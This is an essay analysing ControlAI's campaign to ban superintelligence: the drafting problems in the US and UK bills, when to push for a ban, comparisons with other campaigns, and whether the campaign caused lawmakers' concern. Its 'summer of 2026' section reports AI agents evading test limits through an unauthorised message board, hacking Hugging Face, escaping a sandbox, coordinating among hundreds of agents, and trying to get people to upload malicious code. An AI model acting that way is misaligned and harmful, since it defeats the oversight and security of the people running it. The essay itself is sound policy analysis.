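In November, Del Schlangen criticized the American bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. Schlangen points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six precursor traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they warned that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed.

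He also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, although Casar pointed to the bill when an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders and Casar don't seem to have replied to the article. They could reasonably say that they want to cover some of today's AI, since their bill openly pauses work on the most advanced systems. They could add that a company might be able to keep its model, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised hacking.

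The objection is still strong. Pausing development of the next model is very different from making it a crime to possess the current one. It may also be hard to remove hacking skills without making the model worse at ordinary programming. If a lawmaker agreed to ban a system that doesn't exist yet and the ban turned out to cover the one her staff use, a company's lobbyist would tell her, and she could be annoyed.

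#### How the British draft handles the problem

ControlAI's draft is more careful but doesn't fully avoid the difficulty. It lists four precursor skills that ministers must specify in regulations: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. An AI counts as having one of these skills only if it can act with little meaningful human direction. The main offence covers development, so a company that has already built a capable hacking model wouldn't break the law just by keeping it.

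But a company could commit an offence by making its next model materially better at any of these skills, even unintentionally. For example, a better programming model might also turn out to be better at hacking. A court would then presume there had been a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence, and consider whether the company had given that risk proper thought. The skill of acquiring money is especially broad, because it covers the ability to independently earn enough to buy services or other resources. An AI agent that runs a successful online shop might qualify.

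The draft also forbids work on automating AI research, but only if the AI shapes the research and no person has approved its plans before each material stage. A company could try to avoid this prohibition by having an engineer approve every plan, including plans she barely understands. The draft doesn't require her to understand them, though a strict court might not accept her approval.

The list of skills also depends on ministers, who would have to write regulations describing each skill. A government that disliked the Act could describe the skills very narrowly. The advantage of leaving the descriptions out of the Act is that a government that took it seriously could update them as AI changed.

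A ban on superintelligence can still be drafted, since lawmakers regularly forbid preparations for dangerous things. Building a bomb, for example, can be a crime even if it is never detonated. But the law would be more complicated than the slogan "ban superintelligence" suggests, because it would have to list the precursors it forbids. Campaigners should show supporters that list before asking for their votes, because opponents will certainly show it to them.

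### When to ask for the ban

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A campaigner who agrees about the urgency must still decide whether to demand a ban immediately or collect more acknowledgments from lawmakers first.

Suppose asking for a ban this year has a 5% chance of success, and asking next year, when more lawmakers will have signed a statement acknowledging the risk, has an 8% chance. Suppose also a 20% chance that somebody will have built superintelligence by then. Waiting then has an overall chance of success of 6.4%, which is 80% of 8%.

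She could instead ask this year and, if she loses, ask again next year. If the defeat lowers next year's chance from 8% to 6%, her overall chance is about 9.6%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.06 ≈ 0.096

Asking early is better here unless a defeat would push next year's chance below about 2%. But that depends on having a decent chance this year, and a Ten Minute Rule bill that the government opposes has hardly any. With only a 0.5% chance this year, asking early is worse if a defeat would push next year's chance below about 7.4%.

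A bill like Sobel's is therefore worth introducing mainly if it makes a later one more likely to pass. It may well do so, because it gave the 70 signatories something specific to support, made the government state its position, and let critics find faults in the text while the stakes were low. But ministers have now told the public that a ban is the wrong approach, and changing their minds will be embarrassing. Opponents can also use the draft's mistakes against later proposals for a ban. A campaign can reduce this risk by publishing the text early and inviting hostile lawyers to criticize it before an MP introduces it.

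Waiting also has risks. Governments may agree to something weaker in the meantime, and companies may automate so much of their research that a ban comes too late. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, so ministers might be more open to a demand a few months after refusing it in September. They might equally be less open to it if the public's attention moves on.

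Campaigners can ask lawmakers who already understand enforcement to sponsor a ban, while continuing to brief the others and asking them only to acknowledge the risk. They should also tell the others about the bill, because a lawmaker who signed only to acknowledge the risk may ask the campaign to remove her name if she learns from a newspaper that the campaign is using it to promote a ban.

The next British bill will need sponsors from both main parties, a definition that doesn't criminalise the use of ordinary software, and a convincing answer to what happens if other countries refuse to join. In the meantime, supporters can press Burnham to add a rule to the Manchester Compact that nobody may train a more powerful system until independent experts agree that people can control it. Lawmakers who aren't ready to vote for a ban could support that rule, and if the experts were honest, it would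 have much the same effect as a ban.

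## Working out whether the campaign caused the change

When ControlAI started emailing British lawmakers in late 2024, very few of them had spoken publicly about extinction from AI. Two years later, an MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the prime minister was asking other countries to help keep AI under human control. But in those two years AI also became far more capable, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and people who build AI warned that it could kill everyone. Lawmakers could have become worried even if ControlAI had never briefed them.

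How much credit ControlAI deserves depends on which change we are trying to explain. The signatures on its statement depended on ControlAI writing one. It also drafted Alex Sobel's bill, which almost certainly wouldn't have been in Parliament in September 2026 otherwise. It is much harder to tell whether the campaign made ministers, or MPs it never met, more worried about superintelligence, and a ban would need their votes.

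Others were also trying to worry lawmakers about AI. PauseAI sent MPs a briefing before the December 2025 debate on AI safety. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) was written by someone who had signed a separate open letter calling for an international prohibition. In a Lords exchange on superintelligent AI, one speaker quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control. The speaker could have found that quotation in a ControlAI briefing or in a newspaper.

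### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns to see whether its record is unusual. The comparison can't show what lawmakers would have done without ControlAI. But if similar campaigns usually recruit much more slowly, ControlAI's success is less likely to be something any campaign could have managed. The post comes from a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft, so it makes sense to redo the sums.

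After 16 months, ControlAI had 125 signers, 93 of them at Westminster, and about three staff working on the UK's legislatures. That is about 94 signers a year, or about 31 per staff member. lgonza concludes that the campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in the group.

The closest match to ControlAI's campaign is Zero Hour, a small organisation that asks lawmakers to back its Climate and Nature Bill. Zero Hour gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, so ControlAI recruited about twice as fast. But Zero Hour had only one or two parliamentary staff, so it recruited 22 to 45 lawmakers per worker per year. Its total excludes the devolved legislatures, and excluding them from ControlAI's total as well lowers ControlAI's figure to 23 per worker per year, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range.

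ControlAI was therefore faster, but Zero Hour probably achieved more per worker. lgonza says ControlAI also did better per worker, but this is true only if Zero Hour had more than about 1.4 parliamentary staff, or more than 1.9 if the devolved lawmakers don't count.

The table repeats the calculation for the campaigns that recruited MPs to a specific demand, using lgonza's figures for staff and time.

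| Campaign | Who counts | Total | Per year | Per parliamentary worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | All signers | 125 | 94 | 31 |
| ControlAI | MPs and peers | 93 | 70 | 23 |
| ControlAI | MPs | About 46 | 35 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | MPs and peers | 246 | 45 | 22–45 |
| Zero Hour | MPs | 192 | 35 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | MPs | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | MPs | 412 | 118 | 6–12 |

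ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union. ControlAI recruited lawmakers quickly overall partly because it included peers and devolved lawmakers, who have less power to pass a ban.

These figures are rough. Zero Hour also had about a dozen other people, mostly volunteers, and relied on constituents to press their MPs. Counting their work would make Zero Hour's yield per person much lower. Its average also covers more than five years, and campaigns probably find their easiest recruits early, so a fairer comparison would use each campaign's first 16 months.

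#### Which campaigns to compare

lgonza chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns, which makes ControlAI's speed more impressive. But two of the eight didn't recruit national lawmakers at all. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. Results UK, a development charity, counts more than 375 parliamentarians, but they are members of cross-party groups and haven't signed a demand. These three say little about how fast ControlAI should have gone.

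ControlAI's earlier deepfake campaign would be a better comparison, because the same organisation asked many of the same people. It seems to have attracted MPs at least as quickly. A more neutral method would be to list every campaign from the last ten years that asked MPs to sign something, including those that failed, and pick eight at random.

#### Novelty and commitment

lgonza argues that ControlAI's record is more impressive because its subject was new and strange. The People's Pledge started when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency.

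Novelty also has advantages. In late 2024 no party had a position on superintelligence, no newspaper was attacking MPs for worrying about it, and few other visitors were explaining it to them. By contrast, an MP who backed a referendum in 2011 could get into serious trouble with her party.

lgonza rates what ControlAI asks for as a high commitment, the same as Zero Hour and above the People's Pledge. That seems generous. Zero Hour asks lawmakers to support a particular bill, whereas a signer of the UK statement only asks for binding regulation of some kind. The September letter was closer to Zero Hour's request, so its signatures would make a better comparison.

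#### What the campaigns achieved

Recruiting lawmakers quickly doesn't seem to be enough to win a law. The 192 MPs Zero Hour recruited would make up 30% of the Commons if they all still sat there, about four times ControlAI's share, but lgonza doesn't count Zero Hour among the campaigns that won a law. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, did win one. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. The People's Pledge also had strong public support, and Britain eventually held the referendum it had called for.

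By comparison, ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails. Two successes can't prove that public pressure was what the campaign lacked, and historians could also dispute what caused those successes. But the pattern fits ControlAI's plan, which needs both the public and lawmakers to be worried.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also reported incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) said that one agent had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and that in another case hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days. Narayan also said that some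 agents had tried to get real people to do things such as upload malicious code.

Narayan, the minister for AI, said that normal security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said that AI could seriously threaten public safety if it advanced faster than the means of controlling it. He pointed to £115 million for research on AI and biological threats and for a team to respond to AI incidents. He didn't mention superintelligence, extinction or ControlAI.

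Three days earlier Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to him about the Hugging Face attack. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough. She didn't mention a campaign either. Politicians seldom credit campaigners, so their silence is only weak evidence that the campaign had no effect. But anyone who had read about the attack might have asked her questions.

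Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher and given up his shares, wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed with him. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). ControlAI's material had taken more than two years to get about 200 million views.

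Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Congressional leaders showed little urgency, and President Trump said he had no concerns about human extinction from AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

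This gives some support to Miotti and colleagues, who had argued that governments were doing so little because worried experts kept quiet. When two experts spoke plainly about extinction, Congress noticed. But the episode is evidence for their message more than for briefings, since Coxon didn't need to meet any lawmakers. The message also didn't work on everyone. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility.

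#### The order of events

A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out some explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Sobel proposes an emergency power to shut down data centres |
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face |
| Late July | Sobel calls for a British-led global ban and cites OpenAI |
| 7 September | Narayan makes his statement, and ControlAI publishes its bill |
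| 8 September | Sobel introduces the bill, and Coxon posts his warning |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask for a ban |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce the American bill |

Coxon didn't cause the British bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) announced it the day before his post. The Hugging Face attack may have encouraged Sobel to introduce the bill, but he had been working with ControlAI on AI emergencies since at least March.

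The letter is harder to explain, because its signatories may have agreed in August, or Coxon may have persuaded some of them in the last three days. ControlAI presumably has the dates of their replies. If most of them agreed before 8 September, his warning had little effect on the letter.

The list of signers gives a small clue about the effect of the July attack. On 21 August ControlAI still reported "over 125" UK supporters, the same figure as in May. If lawmakers had kept signing at the earlier pace of 94 a year, it would have had about 153. ControlAI may not have updated the page, MPs are usually away in August, and the staff may have been busy with the bill. But if alarming news were enough to make lawmakers sign, we would expect to see at least some evidence of a jump.

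### Whether the briefings prepared lawmakers

The incidents and the campaign could both have been necessary. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates often keep a proposal ready until a crisis gives politicians a reason to want one. On this view, ControlAI's main achievement by September was that when AI agents started breaking into companies, a British MP had a bill and dozens of colleagues who already understood why he was introducing it.

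The American response looks more varied than the British one. Members of Congress suggested a special session, a new committee, a compulsory "kill switch", cautious policymaking, and a ban. By spring ControlAI had briefed only 18 of the 535 members in person, though it had also met staff in more than 90 offices. In Britain, where it had held at least 160 meetings, more than 70 lawmakers made the same request within days.

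This suggests briefings helped lawmakers agree on what to ask for. But ControlAI organised the British letter, and nobody organised the American remarks, so the British lawmakers were bound to look more united. American lawmakers also introduced a bill for a ban within about two weeks, with far fewer briefings.

Ministers were less affected. On 28 September, in a written answer to Lord Goldsmith's question about international rules on superintelligence, the government repeated that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. When a journalist asked Narayan about Coxon's warning, he replied that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026). A few days later he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism'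 About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). He had evidently noticed the worry in Westminster but thought it was excessive.

#### Comparing countries

lgonza argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause of British lawmakers' acknowledgments because such acknowledgments had happened only in Britain. This was a reasonable argument in May. Since then more than 30 Canadian lawmakers have supported ControlAI's campaign there, which fits the idea that acknowledgment follows the briefings. But a French deputy couldn't have signed, however worried he was, because ControlAI had no French statement.

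A better measure would be the number of speeches about losing control of AI, which lawmakers can give in any country. Researchers could count them before and after July 2026 in Britain and Canada, where ControlAI had campaigned, and in France, Italy and Japan, where it had not. All five countries had the same news.

Even this comparison could be ambiguous. Suppose such speeches rose from 4 a month to 20 in Britain and from 1 to 5 in France. Britain's increase was larger by 12 speeches a month, which the campaign might explain. But speeches increased fivefold in both countries, so the campaign might explain only why Britain started from a higher level. Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and newspapers in the same language as Coxon's post could also have affected the number of speeches in Britain. Five countries are too few to separate all these influences.

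#### Comparing lawmakers

Comparing briefed and unbriefed members of the same legislature avoids most of these problems, because they all see the same news. ControlAI could start with the 18 members of Congress it had briefed by spring. If 50 of the 535 members called for urgent action in September, we would expect the 50 to include fewer than two of the 18 by chance. If they included eight, the briefings may well have prepared those members to speak out, although members who agree to meet ControlAI are probably more worried to begin with.

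ControlAI's count of public declarations includes only what lawmakers said after a briefing, so a peer who had been warning about AI for years would count as soon as he met the staff and gave another speech. Counting speeches in the six months before and after each briefing would partly fix this, but it wouldn't show whether lawmakers briefed shortly before July spoke up because of the briefing or the Hugging Face attack.

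Briefing lawmakers in random order would solve both problems. Suppose 100 lawmakers agree to a briefing. ControlAI could brief a random 50 this month and the other 50 three months later, then compare what the two groups said before the second group was briefed. Both groups would see the same news and, on average, be equally curious about AI. If 20% of the briefed lawmakers spoke publicly about superintelligence and only 4% of those still waiting did, the difference would be about two and a half times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

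Three advisers can't meet 100 people at once anyway, so the test would barely slow the campaign. It might slightly underestimate the effect, because briefed lawmakers may talk to colleagues who are still waiting. If another AI system broke out of a test during those three months, ControlAI would also learn whether briefed lawmakers respond to such news differently from those still waiting.

Neither comparison would show whether other people could get the same results. lgonza admits that the British figures can't separate the method from the skill of the people using it. The Canadian campaign provides a little evidence on this, since Miotti and colleagues say their only staff member there briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year with no previous experience in policy. But he worked for ControlAI and could point to its British list.

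### What the money might buy

Miotti and colleagues roughly estimate a 10% chance of a ban with $50 million a year and a 30% chance with $500 million. If the chance is zero with no money, the first $50 million adds 0.2 percentage points per million, and the next $450 million adds about 0.04 per million, less than a quarter as much.

Diminishing returns are plausible. In their most pessimistic case, spending 30 times as much on advertising would produce only four times as many views. But they admit that the figures are mostly gut feeling. The $50 million could be anything from $30 million to $80 million, which alone would put the first figure anywhere between 0.13 and 0.33 points per million. The budgets are also annual, so if a ban took three years, the first 10 points would cost $150 million and the first figure would fall to 0.07.

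#### Six conditions

The estimate assumes that:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates of what money buys, such as views per dollar spent on advertising, turn out to be right.
3. Its approach works at about $50 million a year, and it can keep raising that much if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
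5. Governments that support a ban act on the right understanding of the danger, and public debate doesn't become too confused for their actions to work.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, join a ban and try to enforce it, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter everyone else.

For the six to have a 10% chance of all holding, each needs an average chance of about 68%, given that the earlier ones hold. If the first three each have a 90% chance, the last three still need about 52% each.

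Putting better than even odds on an agreement that binds or deters China is optimistic, and an online critic reasonably asked whether the three had a forecasting record to justify that confidence.

#### The chance of a ban without ControlAI

The 10% is the total chance of a ban, including whatever chance there would be without ControlAI's campaign. Suppose that chance would be 4%, because AI agents keep breaking out of tests and researchers keep resigning. The first $50 million would then add 6 percentage points, or 0.12 per million dollars.

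Miotti and colleagues made their estimate before the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents probably raised the chance of a ban, but they could have made ControlAI's work either more or less valuable. Briefings may achieve more when lawmakers are already frightened, or frightened lawmakers may take up the subject without being briefed.

The stakes are so large that the campaign could be worth funding even if the estimate is far too high. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a ban would remove that risk, raising the chance of a ban by 10 percentage points would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the true effect were a tenth of that, $50 million would still save about eight million lives on average, at roughly $6 each. But the same arithmetic makes almost any plan to prevent extinction look worth funding, so a donor should compare ControlAI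 with other plans with the same aim, such as research on controlling AI or on verifying a treaty.

### Results that would count against the strategy

ControlAI could publish in advance a few results that would make it doubt the strategy. A campaign that waits until afterwards to say what it expected can explain away nearly any disappointment. The end of 2027 would be a fair date to check for those results, because it is three years after the campaign began and the Big Ask took three and a half years to get from its launch to an Act of Parliament.

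| Measure | Position in 2026 | Result that would count against the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches on superintelligence by briefed lawmakers | 21 public declarations after briefings | Lawmakers who are waiting for a briefing speak about it just as often |
| MPs who publicly support a ban | Some of the 70 or more who signed the letter | Fewer than 65, a tenth of the Commons |
| The government's position | No to a ban, but a "full range of potential interventions" under consideration | Ministers still refuse any legal power to stop a dangerous project |
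| Public concern | AI matters to voters mainly through jobs, bills and children | AI becomes a top-ten issue, but hardly anyone who names it mentions losing control |
| Other countries | More than 30 supporters in Canada | No other G7 parliament reaches 30 within a year of the first briefings |

The government's phrase comes from a letter that Narayan sent to the chair of the business committee two weeks after rejecting Sobel's bill (Narayan, 2026). The phrase doesn't commit him to anything, but it would be awkward to reconcile with permanently ruling out new powers.

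Total mentions of AI in Parliament don't belong in the table, because they will almost certainly rise whatever ControlAI does. The number of signatures doesn't belong there either, because it could keep growing while ministers ignore it.

If briefed lawmakers spoke publicly about extinction risk no more often than those still waiting for a briefing, the meetings would be achieving little, and the money would be better spent on something else. If they spoke much more often but ministers didn't change their positions, ControlAI should put more of its effort into ministers and the public. If voters worried about AI only because of jobs, governments could address their concerns without a ban.

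Donors could use the same results to decide how much to give. A funder considering $50 million could first pay for a year of randomly timed briefings, which would cost far less, and release the rest only if the briefed lawmakers had done more than those still waiting.
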